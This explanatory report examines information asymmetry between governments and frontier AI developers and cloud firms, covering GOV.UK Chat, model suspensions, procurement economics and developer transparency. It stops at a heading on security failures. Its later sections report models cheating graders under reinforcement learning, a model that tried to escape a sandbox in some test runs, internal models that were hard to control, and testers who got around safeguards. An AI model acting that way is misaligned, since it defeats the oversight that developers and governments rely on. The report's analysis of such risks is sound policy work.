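# Information asymmetry between states and the frontier AI developers and cloud firms they depend on

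## What do governments depend on, and what do they not know?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence, buy it, and run a growing number of public services on it. A few companies build the most capable models and own the data centres where those models run, and they know far more about both than governments do. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a deal or regulatory relationship knows relevant facts that the other does not. Most governments face the added difficulty that the companies are foreign and answer to another country's law.

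A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A hyperscaler, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, is one of the largest cloud companies and rents out computing worldwide. A supplier's home state is the state where it is based and whose law therefore binds it, usually the United States or China. A dependent state relies on models or cloud services from companies under another state's law.

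### One question, from the ministry to the chip

The United Kingdom is a dependent state in this sense, and it publishes enough about its services to show what it depends on. Its official phone app includes a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which uses the government's own guidance to answer questions about tax, benefits, driving and other topics. The chatbot uses Anthropic's Claude, running on AWS. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users when the government opened the chatbot to all of them in May 2026. The fullest account of how the chatbot works is *GOV.UK Chat*, a technical record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, when the service was still in trials. Its sample questions include how to apply for a UTR, the reference number that identifies a taxpayer.

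That question first reaches software that the government runs. The software rejects the question if it finds a phone number, email address or card number, and otherwise saves it in a database for twelve months. An Amazon model then turns the question into a string of numbers so that a search index can find passages of guidance with a similar meaning. The index covers about 100,000 pages, cut into roughly 700,000 pieces. Up to this point, the government controls nearly everything that will shape the answer, although the underlying machines belong to AWS. Authorised staff can read the questions and replies.

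The question and the matching passages then go to Claude Sonnet 4, which writes the reply. The government has less control over this step. A model like this consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds to any input. The government cannot inspect or alter the weights. Its software sends text to the model through an interface and gets text back. The government can change the instructions and passages it sends, and it can filter the replies (a further pass through a language model checks each reply before the user sees it). The GOV.UK team does not train the model, and DSIT describes the team as constantly watching for updates that might affect the service.

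AWS's *Data protection*, part of the documentation for its model-hosting service Bedrock, explains that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter. Anthropic therefore sees neither the taxpayer's question nor the answer. It knows the most about the model but rather little about what the ministry does with it, and the ministry has to trust AWS, which operates the machines. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a jobseekers' assistant on Claude models in its own AWS accounts, and its *Work Hub privacy policy* tells users that AWS may process their data only on the ministry's instructions. This is a legal limit, and a ministry has few means of its own to check from outside whether AWS complies.

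The terms are stricter for some newer models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer that wants to use Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 must let AWS keep its prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days, for possible review by AWS. Anthropic sets this condition and decides which customers may be exempted. If a ministry has set its account to keep nothing, its requests to these models fail. AWS tells customers that they always control their retention policy, which is formally true because a ministry can refuse the condition and do without the model.

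Anthropic also decides how long a model stays available on its own platforms. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. On 14 April 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4, and it withdrew the model 62 days later. GOV.UK Chat launched publicly between those two dates. AWS sets separate retirement dates for models on Bedrock, so a government customer there has to follow AWS's calendar and cannot rely on Anthropic's emails. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but it keeps them itself. The customer has to test a replacement and switch to it in time.

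Governments also depend on the data centres and chips that run the model. According to the GOV.UK record, the model is in AWS's Ireland region with "cross-regional inference", which means AWS may process a request in another of its regions. DWP promises jobseekers that hosting and processing will take place in the UK. A ministry can choose among such options and read the logs of its own account, but AWS controls the buildings, the machines and how work is allocated among them. Neither the GOV.UK record nor the DWP policy names the chips used. The United States controls about 75% of AI computing power, and CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists Nvidia and AMD as the main American chip firms.

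The US government can intervene wherever an American company does the work. In June 2026 it ordered the suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models (*US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, Computer Weekly, 2026). The order did not name the older model listed in the GOV.UK record, and Anthropic now lists both suspended models as active. But a contract with AWS or Anthropic does not protect a ministry in another country from such an order.

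### Running the model, and testing it

A government can depend on fewer companies by running a model itself. This requires an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing consent. Lambert (2025), a data scientist at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, writes about self-hosting in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*. No developer can retire a copy that a ministry already holds, and if the ministry also owns the machines, no cloud company handles the prompts. The ministry then has to find the hardware and engineers.

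Local hosting does not settle who controls the technology. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, combining Chinese models with hardware on the customer's premises. CSET points out that these buyers still depend on Chinese technology even though they host the system domestically.

However a government gets its model, it will want to evaluate it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, including under deliberate attack. To evaluate its chatbot, the GOV.UK Chat team compared replies with ideal answers written in advance, had people judge accuracy and completeness, and tried hostile inputs. It also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on jailbreaking, the practice of getting a chatbot to produce output outside its intended use. (An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests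 advanced models and advises on their risks.) The testers found the chatbot resilient overall but cautioned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreaking attempt would fail.

A ministry with the right staff can test one application of a model already on sale through the ordinary interface. To learn what a new model could do in anyone's hands before its general release, a government needs pre-deployment access, which is permission for the government or an outside evaluator to test the model before then. The developer decides whether to grant this access unless a law compels it.

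### Missing facts, missing skill, missing alternatives

The complaint that governments "don't understand AI" conflates three problems that can occur independently. A government may lack facts, such as what a model can do or what a service costs to supply. It may lack people with the skill to interpret the facts it has. Or it may lack alternatives to its current suppliers, so that even a well-informed official cannot switch.

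GOV.UK Chat is a fair example of a government team that has technical skill and some choice of supplier but lacks facts about the model it uses. The team built its own test sets and could measure how well the model answered questions about tax, and the Government Digital Service has claimed 90% accuracy for the chatbot. Trendall recounts that the project began on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude. Yet in the public record, the entry for the model's architecture is a link to Anthropic's launch announcement, so the record relies on the company that sells the model to explain how it works.

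Procurement follows the same pattern. When an MP asked DWP in October 2026 how it buys AI, the ministry replied that suppliers must provide "relevant AI and security evidence", which it then assesses against the government's security requirements (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The checks continue throughout the contract and may well be thorough, but they start with evidence from the supplier, which has an interest in making the sale.

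It can be just as hard for a government to find out what other customers pay. When Albania introduced a virtual assistant built on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, the state agency in charge gave no financial details, according to SeeNews. Albanian officials presumably knew the price, but another government negotiating with Microsoft would not. Microsoft knows what all its customers pay, and a supplier that alone knows its costs and its other deals can charge more than it could if the buyer knew them too.

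Open-weight models are the clearest case in which a government lacks only skill. Anyone can download the weights, run experiments on them and compare rival models, so a great deal can be learned about them, and no supplier can cut off a copy already made. But a government without engineers gets little benefit from this access.

The British civil service has a milder version of this problem. In 2011 the government set out to end its reliance on a small group of large IT contractors. Chad Bond, an executive at the technology firm Zaizi, told Think Digital Partners (2025) that it succeeded, but that the reforms left the public sector reliant on the large cloud companies and short of the in-house skills it needed for the new way of working. Zaizi sells to the public sector, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. Members of Parliament have raised related worries about civil-service pay, and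 The Stack, in its coverage of their findings, reports that the civil service hopes to second staff from the private sector.

Large technology companies have such people. Anthropic gave the GOV.UK Chat team advice and engineering support, and says the government's employment assistant came from joint work that followed a memorandum of understanding in February 2025. This kind of help gets services built, but it also means that some of the people explaining a product to the government work for the company selling it.

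Britain's problem in June 2026 was a lack of alternatives to the suspended Claude models. It has one of the best-known testing bodies in the world, and its officials could form their own view of the models, but that did nothing to restore access. The prime minister's office lobbied the White House for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Moving to another American developer would not have removed the risk. In July a House of Commons committee pointed to the Anthropic restrictions and the limits that followed on OpenAI's newest models, and warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Britain has little more choice in cloud services, since 95% of its central and local public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud in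 2023/24, according to a figure cited by The Next Web (2026).

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* that almost no country can feasibly build and control the whole AI supply chain at home, because a few places or firms dominate at layer after layer, from minerals and energy through chips to models. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies at each layer, spreads its purchases across suppliers and partners, and insists on portable systems. The study discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both institutions behind it, and those firms would plainly prefer that customers manage their dependence rather than end it. The countries that CSET examines provide further support for the factual claim, since they also mix domestic and foreign layers. India is building its own language models while much of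 its cloud and model development runs on American services, and France backs the developer Mistral, which builds its data centres in partnership with Nvidia.

### Four positions

The home states, the United States and China, are in the strongest position because each has leading developers, large cloud companies and chip designers under its own law. A home state is much less likely to lack alternatives, and it can order a supplier to act or to stop. It can still lack information, because domestic companies do not automatically disclose their internal test results.

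Other states, especially the United Kingdom, have strong testing bodies. A respected evaluator gives a government its own source of facts, and developers who value its findings have a reason to cooperate. If such a state has few domestic suppliers, it is still exposed to decisions made in Washington or Beijing.

A large market gives a government another kind of influence. The European Union can set conditions for selling to its consumers and businesses, and its AI Act applies to developers wherever they are based. India has a vast population of potential users. A supplier that leaves either market loses revenue, and small countries can seldom threaten suppliers with such a loss.

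Most states have none of these things. Albania is one of them, though it has adopted AI eagerly. Its assistant Diella, created with Microsoft for the state's online services portal, has helped users with about one million digital inquiries and documents, according to Fortune (2025). A government in this position can still bargain and choose among offers, but it usually accepts terms that companies wrote with larger customers in mind.

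Some states belong in more than one group. The United States is a home state with a testing body and a very large market. France is Mistral's home state and shares in the EU's market power, but still buys American chips. Singapore doesn't fit the groups well. It is small, but it draws on both American and Chinese suppliers and has built language models for Southeast Asia, so it has more alternatives than its size would suggest. Positions can also change. Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, which would bring it into one of the world's largest regulated markets but would not in itself add engineers to its civil service.

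## Why does knowing less weaken a buyer or a regulator?

A government that does not know what a service costs to supply has to guess what price the supplier will accept. Suppose a service is worth 150 to the government and costs the supplier either 60 or 100, with equal probability. Only the supplier knows which. The government makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the supplier accepts any price that covers its cost.

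| Government's offer | Gain if the cost is 60 | Gain if the cost is 100 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 90 | 0 (supplier refuses) | 45 |
| The exact cost, if known | 90 | 50 | 70 |

A government that doesn't know the supplier's cost does best to offer 100, which gains it 50. Knowing the cost would raise its average gain to 70, so the knowledge is worth 20. The supplier currently gets that 20 on average, because it receives 40 more than it needs whenever its cost is 60. Economists call this extra gain an information rent, and the supplier keeps it because the buyer or regulator cannot observe its true costs or capabilities.

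Knowing less can also prevent a worthwhile deal. If the service were worth only 130 to the government, the low offer would bring it a larger gain on average (35, against 30 for the high offer). Half the time the government would then go without a service worth 30 more than it costs to supply, and neither side would get that 30.

In the earlier example of the service worth 150, knowing the supplier's cost is worth 20 to the government, so a study that reveals it for 15 leaves the government 5 better off. For a state a tenth the size, the service is worth 15 and costs the supplier 6 or 10, so knowing which is worth only 2. The study still costs 15, because a supplier's costs are about as hard to understand for a small contract as for a large one, so the small state is better off without it. If ten such states shared the study, each would pay 1.5 and come out 0.5 ahead, which is also the basic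 case for shared testing. Sharing works only if the same finding is useful to all ten and none of them waits for the others to pay.

The example assumes that the government sets the price, which favors it. If the supplier sets the price instead and knows what the service is worth to the government, it can charge just under 150. The government then gains almost nothing, whether or not it knows the supplier's cost. A small ministry that buys cloud services at list price is close to this position. Knowing the supplier's costs helps a buyer most when it can refuse, make a counter-offer or regulate the price.

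### Regulating a firm with unknown costs

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) examines what a regulator should do if it can set prices and pay subsidies but only the firm knows its costs. If the regulator simply asked the firm for its costs and set the price accordingly, the firm would exaggerate them. Instead, the regulator announces in advance the price and subsidy that will follow from each possible report. A firm that reports a higher cost may charge a higher price but sells less, and the regulator chooses the prices and subsidies so that no firm makes a loss and none gains by lying.

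A regulator that doesn't know a firm's costs has to pay the firm to report them honestly. Firms with low costs therefore keep a rent, and every firm except the most efficient charges more than a fully informed regulator would allow, according to a review by Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*. The regulator could avoid the higher prices by giving the firm the whole social surplus, meaning the value to consumers minus the cost of production. Baron and Myerson point out that the firm would then choose the efficient price in its own interest. Governments object to such a transfer because they care more about consumers than about shareholders, and because the taxes that fund subsidies also do harm. A dependent state has a further reason to object, since many of the shareholders live abroad.

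Hidden information is a fact that the firm knows and the regulator does not, such as what it costs a frontier developer to run a model, or the results of its internal tests. Hidden action is something the firm does, or fails to do, that the regulator cannot observe, such as taking care in those tests or guarding the model's weights against theft. Disclosure can solve the problem of hidden information, but hidden action calls for monitoring, or for payments and penalties that depend on results.

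*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) puts both problems into one model. The cost of production is C = β − e, where β measures how inefficient the firm inherently is and e is the effort its manager puts into cutting costs. The regulator can read C in the accounts but sees neither β nor e. A cost of 80 might come from an efficient firm that makes little effort or from a less efficient one that works hard. Seeing a supplier's accounts therefore removes only part of the asymmetry.

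In the best contract the firm announces the cost it expects, and the government then pays a lump sum, a, plus a share, b, of any overrun:

payment = a + b × (actual cost − announced cost)

Both a and b depend on the announcement. If b is 1, the government reimburses every overrun and the manager has no reason to economise. If b is 0, the price is fixed and the manager keeps every saving. Offering every firm a fixed price would be expensive, because the lump sum would have to be large enough for the least efficient firm, and efficient firms could pose as inefficient ones to collect it. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the government therefore offers the fixed price only to the most efficient firm and shares overruns with the rest, accepting some waste to hold down rents. With b at 0.4, for example, the government bears 4 of an overrun of 10.

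Industries with long regulatory histories provide some evidence for this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a survey written for Tirole's economics prize, cites studies of telephone companies under price caps, which work like fixed-price contracts. On average, these companies charged less and earned more than companies whose prices followed their costs, as the model predicts. The survey cautions that efficient firms may have been the ones that chose the caps. It also cites a result that is encouraging for an overstretched ministry. Under certain assumptions, offering a choice between two contracts, one that reimburses costs and one that fixes the price, secures at least three quarters of the benefit of the full scheme.

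A fixed price also rewards a supplier for cutting quality where the customer cannot see it. Laffont and Tirole found that cost-sharing is the better choice for goods whose quality buyers discover only after purchase, if the regulator cares a lot about quality. Much AI is like this, because a ministry can check a chatbot's answers to its own test questions, but rare failures appear only in use. A developer under pressure to cut costs might also skimp on safety precautions. *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly* (Hiriart and Thomas, 2015) extends the model to a firm that has limited liability for the harm it causes and whose spending on accident prevention the regulator cannot observe. It finds that the regulator can always reward cost-cutting and prevention together.

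The government in the example can spend less by running its study only in some cases. Caillaud and colleagues describe a scheme by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator audits only the firms that report high costs, because those are the reports worth faking. Our government could promise to run its study whenever the supplier claims a cost of 100, and to fine a supplier that had lied, so that lying would no longer be profitable. It would run the study half the time, and its average gain would be 62.5, against 55 if it studied every case. It has to commit in advance, because once suppliers tell the truth, each study looks like a waste of money. The small state still couldn't justify the expense, since it would spend 7.5 on average for knowledge worth 2.

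Most governments buy from the same suppliers repeatedly, which gives suppliers a reason to hide low costs. A firm that reveals a low cost this year can expect a lower offer next year, so it conceals its efficiency or stops improving, which economists call the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole (1988) proved that a regulator unable to commit beyond the current contract can never get every type of firm to reveal its efficiency at the start. A regulator may do better by promising to check costs less often, for instance by reviewing a price cap only at long intervals.

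Knowing less does not always hurt a regulator. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) covers a firm that knows more than its regulator about what customers want. If each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, the regulator can get the firm to use that knowledge entirely for the public's benefit, but if each extra unit costs less, the regulator gains nothing from what the firm knows.

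Economists developed this theory for natural monopolies such as water mains and railways, where a second network would cost too much to build and a national regulator can set the price. Frontier developers, by contrast, have rivals and often replace their models. According to the Academy's survey, temporary monopoly profits may be acceptable in such markets for the sake of innovation. Few governments can tax or subsidise a foreign developer at will. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) study a regulator that cannot make or demand payments. They find that a simple price cap is then often the best policy, though in some cases the best cap drives high-cost firms out. If a dependent state capped the price of a frontier model, the developer might stop selling there.

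A regulator usually cares more about what a frontier model can do than about what it costs, and the theory of information rents fits capabilities worst. A developer that conceals a dangerous capability does earn a kind of rent, because it avoids delay and the expense of safeguards. But the harm may fall on people outside any contract, and it can be far larger than the rent.

### When the developer does not know either

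The models above assume that somebody knows the relevant fact. If instead neither side knows whether the service will cost 60 or 100, the government can offer 80. The supplier expects to break even and accepts, and the government gains 70 on average, as much as it would with full knowledge. The supplier earns no information rent because it has no private knowledge at signing. This result depends on the supplier bearing the loss if the cost turns out to be 100. Caillaud and colleagues note that if the firm can go bankrupt or has limited liability, the situation again resembles one in which it knew its costs from the start.

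*Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes deals in which the two sides know equally little when they sign and one learns more afterwards. The sale of an AI model can be similar when the developer releases it before finding out everything it can do. The developer is likely to be the side that learns more, since it holds the weights and has the staff and computing power to experiment with them. A duty to disclose known risks at the moment of sale would miss whatever the developer learned later. A continuing duty would cover this, but it might also make the developer less keen to look for risks.

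A price of 80 accounts for an uncertain cost because good and bad outcomes average out, but no price can account for an undiscovered ability to help attackers break into networks. Somebody has to run experiments to find it, and a government that relies on the developer to run them also relies on the developer's choice of what to test.

### The cost of leaving

Lock-in is a customer's inability to leave a supplier without losing a lot of money, time or function. Suppose the government has used the service for some years and a rival now offers an equivalent for 70. If moving costs 50, the incumbent can charge up to 120 without losing the customer. Even if the government learns that the service costs the incumbent 60 to provide, it has no better alternative to use as a threat. If moving cost 80 or more, the incumbent could charge 150, restrained only by the government's option of doing without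 the service.

These prices cover a whole contract. A government that expects to stay with the rival for five years can spread the moving cost over five annual bills, so the incumbent can add 10 a year. The premium also depends on what the government believes. Ministries seldom know what a move would cost until they attempt one, whereas a large supplier has watched many customers leave. If the incumbent persuades the ministry that moving would cost 80 when it would really cost 50, it can charge an extra 30.

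A far-sighted buyer would bargain at the outset, while suppliers are still competing for the contract. It might get an initial discount to offset later price rises, or a promise of help with switching suppliers. But the minister who negotiates the discount may have left office by the time prices rise.

Some AI services are harder for a customer to leave than others. The GOV.UK Chat project continued after a change of model during development. Switching to another cloud is a bigger job, because the customer has to move years of records and change security arrangements and staff habits. Nearly all British public bodies buy hyperscale cloud services.

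### Who gains power once the money is spent?

Investment can also trap the supplier. The economist Raymond Vernon described this in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies and governments that Eden (2000) revisits in *The realist adjusts the sails*. A mining company choosing where to invest can play countries off against each other, so a host government has to offer it good terms. Once the mine is dug, the company cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes, demand more local jobs or, in the extreme, seize the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the terms both sides first accepted do not last.

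Governments nationalised many foreign mines and oilfields in the early 1970s, which seemed to support Vernon's argument. Even then, some companies could protect themselves. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes two American copper companies that Chile nationalised. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing.

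Outside natural resources, the pattern is much weaker. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power explained the deals they got, but it did not shift steadily to the host country. Kobrin concluded that where technology keeps changing and production crosses borders, companies lose bargaining power very slowly and may even gain it. Eden and colleagues recount that in Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest before the manufacturers arrived, because they wanted access to its market.

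Vernon's argument applies reasonably well to a data centre's building but poorly to the service run from it. As with a mine, the operator cannot move the land, the building or the grid connection, and the host government can tax them or charge more for power. But much of what makes the site useful comes from elsewhere. The company can manage the software remotely, stop supplying updates and withhold the next generation of chips, so a government that seized the building might be left with ageing hardware and no working service. Eden and colleagues list continual new investment among the ways a company can keep a host dependent, and AI hardware needs such investment.

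Many dependent states have no major AI data centre on their territory to use as leverage. At the time of a Carnegie Endowment survey, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. When a ministry's requests go to a data centre in another country, any leverage that comes from hosting the site belongs to that country.

Hosts have more room to bargain before construction starts. In April 2026 Maine's House of Representatives voted to halt the building of large data centres until November 2027, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). A company that has not yet built has to take such a bill seriously, whether or not it becomes law, but it can also look elsewhere. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* describes how secretive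 site selection sets American states and towns against each other and rushes local officials into complicated deals. The officials may not know what the company has offered their neighbours.

### Surveillance and denial through a hub

A supplier's government can also gain leverage over a buyer, as Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence*. Many international networks grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where others already have. Banks, for instance, send payment messages through SWIFT, a shared service they would struggle to replace. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over one can put it to political use. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in the network.

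Farrell and Newman distinguish the "panopticon effect", in which a state gathers information that passes through a network hub, from the "chokepoint effect", in which it denies others the use of the hub or penalises them for using it. Surveillance widens the gap in knowledge directly, because a government that can read another's traffic may learn what the other wants, and how badly, before they negotiate. The prospect of being cut off puts pressure on a government even when no one states the threat.

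A state can use a hub to watch other states or cut them off only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to act. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could use the internet for surveillance but lacked the institutions to cut other states off from it. The suspension of June 2026, however, showed America's allies that Washington can cut other states off from frontier models.

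The theory suits some layers of AI better than others. Farrell and Newman distinguish hub power from simple dependence on one supplier, and they exempt commodities that many sellers offer and that need no shared network. A hyperscaler that serves thousands of public bodies looks much like a hub. A language model is more like an imported part, which a customer can replace on its own if an adequate substitute exists. AWS's design for Bedrock also keeps customers' prompts away from Anthropic, so American jurisdiction over the developer does not by itself give American authorities access to a ministry's conversations. Each use of a chokepoint gives customers a reason to pay for alternatives, including open-weight models. Farrell and Newman expect established networks to resist such efforts in the short and medium term but accept that networks may change in the longer run.

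### Reasoning from the supplier's facts

Even a regulator with skilled staff and legal powers can end up serving the industry it oversees, an outcome known as regulatory capture. In a model that Laffont and Tirole published in 1991, a treasury relies on an agency to find out a firm's costs, and the firm can reward the agency for keeping quiet, either with a bribe or with a well-paid job later. In the example at the start of this section, a supplier with a cost of 60 keeps an information rent of 40 as long as nobody reports its cost, so it would pay up to 40 for silence. The treasury can outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for reporting, or it can shrink the rent with cost-sharing contracts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes more generally that larger information rents make collusion harder to prevent.

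Companies can capture a regulator through information alone, without bribes or favours. An agency that does little research of its own relies on the companies for test results and for views on which risks are serious and what safeguards would cost. Even if all of this is accurate, the companies have chosen what to measure and what to send, and over time the agency's sense of what is normal comes from them.

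It can take little persuasion to raise the government's offer, as in the version of the example where the service is worth 130. A government that thinks the two costs equally likely offers 60. Suppose industry briefings convince it that the chance of a high cost is 60%. The low offer is now worth 28 on average and the high offer 30, so the government offers 100. A supplier whose cost is really 60 then gains 40 without lying about its own business.

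Every regulator of a technical industry uses evidence from the companies it regulates, so doing so is not proof of capture. The DWP also starts from suppliers' evidence when it buys AI. The risk of capture depends on whether its officials can check a sample of that evidence, ask for something the supplier would rather not provide, and consult people with no stake in the sale. Frontier developers also have reason to expose weaknesses in their competitors' products, which makes it harder for any one company to control what an agency hears. That check is weaker on questions where the developers share an interest, such as how much a new rule would cost.

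## What do frontier developers know that governments do not?

A frontier developer knows what went into its models, how they performed in tests, who uses them, what has gone wrong and what it plans to release next. It publishes part of this, mostly when it launches a model, and tells some governments a little more in private. Only its staff and suppliers know the rest, and each supplier knows only part of it.

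### Measuring what developers publish

The broadest survey of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish each year. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that other products can build on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models: 34 on the resources used to build the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Seven companies filled in a report themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from public documents. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

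The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. The large American developers that appeared in all three editions placed near the middle.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

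Scores fell after 2024 partly because the test became harder. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, tightened many others and kept nine unchanged, and they scored a different set of companies. But seven of the nine companies scored in both editions lost points, and some stopped disclosing certain facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025.

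A score like this is a poor guide to what a government knows. It covers only public disclosure, so a company that briefs a regulator in confidence gets no credit. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese developers may answer to their government through channels the index does not capture. Every question has equal weight, so publishing terms of use counts as much as publishing the cost of training. A point shows only that a company disclosed something, and nobody audited the answers. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not. The flagship models date from May 2025, and the scores do not cover models that the companies had not yet released.

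### What goes into a model

Only the developer sees all of its training data. Publishers that license text to it and workers who write examples for it see only their own contributions. On basic properties such as the data's size and mix of languages, the 13 companies earned 15% of the available points, and eight of them earned none. Only IBM names the sources it licenses. Copyright lawsuits give developers a financial reason not to disclose more (Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion), and Google argues that details about its data could help attackers poison it.

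A ministry that knew the mix of languages in each model's training data could guess which models were likely to serve speakers of a minority language, and run its trials on those. It would also want to know whether the training data contained the questions later used to test the model, because a model that has seen the questions will look better than it is. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses this overlap.

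Roughly half of frontier developers describe the stages of training. The details of those stages would help an AI safety institute decide what to look for. For example, much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests, and this can teach it to cheat. An institute that knew how a developer graded its model could check for cheating that the grading would miss.

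The computing behind a model is slightly easier to observe, since a cloud company knows what it rented out and a chip maker knows what it sold. Nine of the 13 companies name their computing provider, but only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, state how much computing their final training run used. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers whose models probably used the most computing, judging by outside estimates, disclose the least. Google argues that exact figures, combined with other technical details, would help competitors and attackers work out its methods.

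Governments want these figures because the size of a training run is a rough way to decide which models need scrutiny. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that a government would rather monitor training than use because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. The paper also cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so such figures quickly go out of date. A government that knew how much computing a developer had used, but not its methods, could therefore badly underestimate a new model's abilities.

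Computing also determines cost. Again, only IBM and Writer publish how much time and computing their model needs for a specified task. Of everything in the index, this is closest to the hidden cost of 60 or 100 in the earlier pricing example. A buyer with that figure for Claude or GPT could make a much better offer. IBM also puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, but the model is too small for this to be much help in estimating what a frontier developer spends.

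### Test results

Companies are most open about what their models do well. Twelve of the 13 companies publish capability tests, which help sell the product. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and three published evidence that their safeguards work. Only IBM released enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies fear lawsuits if they document a danger and a customer is later harmed.

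Developers publish some candid information about risk. Anthropic releases its models with a system card, a long document about how the model behaved in testing. Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, an article for the news site Axios, that according to the card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete its task without escaping. An official who read this might keep software based on the model away from sensitive networks until the government's own staff had tried it.

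The official would still be reading about tests that Anthropic chose, designed and graded. A government with access to the systems can discover things the developer did not know. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes non-public versions of their safeguards. The government testers found several ways around the safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

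### Models used only inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that a model's system card usually appears on the day of public release or shortly afterwards. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for some time. Anthropic, for example, chose to tell the public that its staff had used Claude Mythos widely in the later stages of its development and had reported that an early version made them about four times as productive on average.

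In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, because they had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

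The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Public evidence supports its claims about capability, since an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Its claims about control are harder to check, because a government without its own access to the models has to weigh the word of anonymous employees against a spokesperson's.

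Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could report what share of their computing goes to internal models, how long those models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training software a human expert reviews. If the first two figures rose quickly, a government might conclude that AI was speeding up AI research and bring forward its own preparations. If experts reviewed only a small proportion of the changes, it might ask for an inspection. These facts matter even to a ministry that buys only public models, because a flawed internal model could corrupt the training data of the next product. Publishing the figures could alarm competitors into moving faster, so Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give the sensitive ones to regulators in confidence.

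### Security failures

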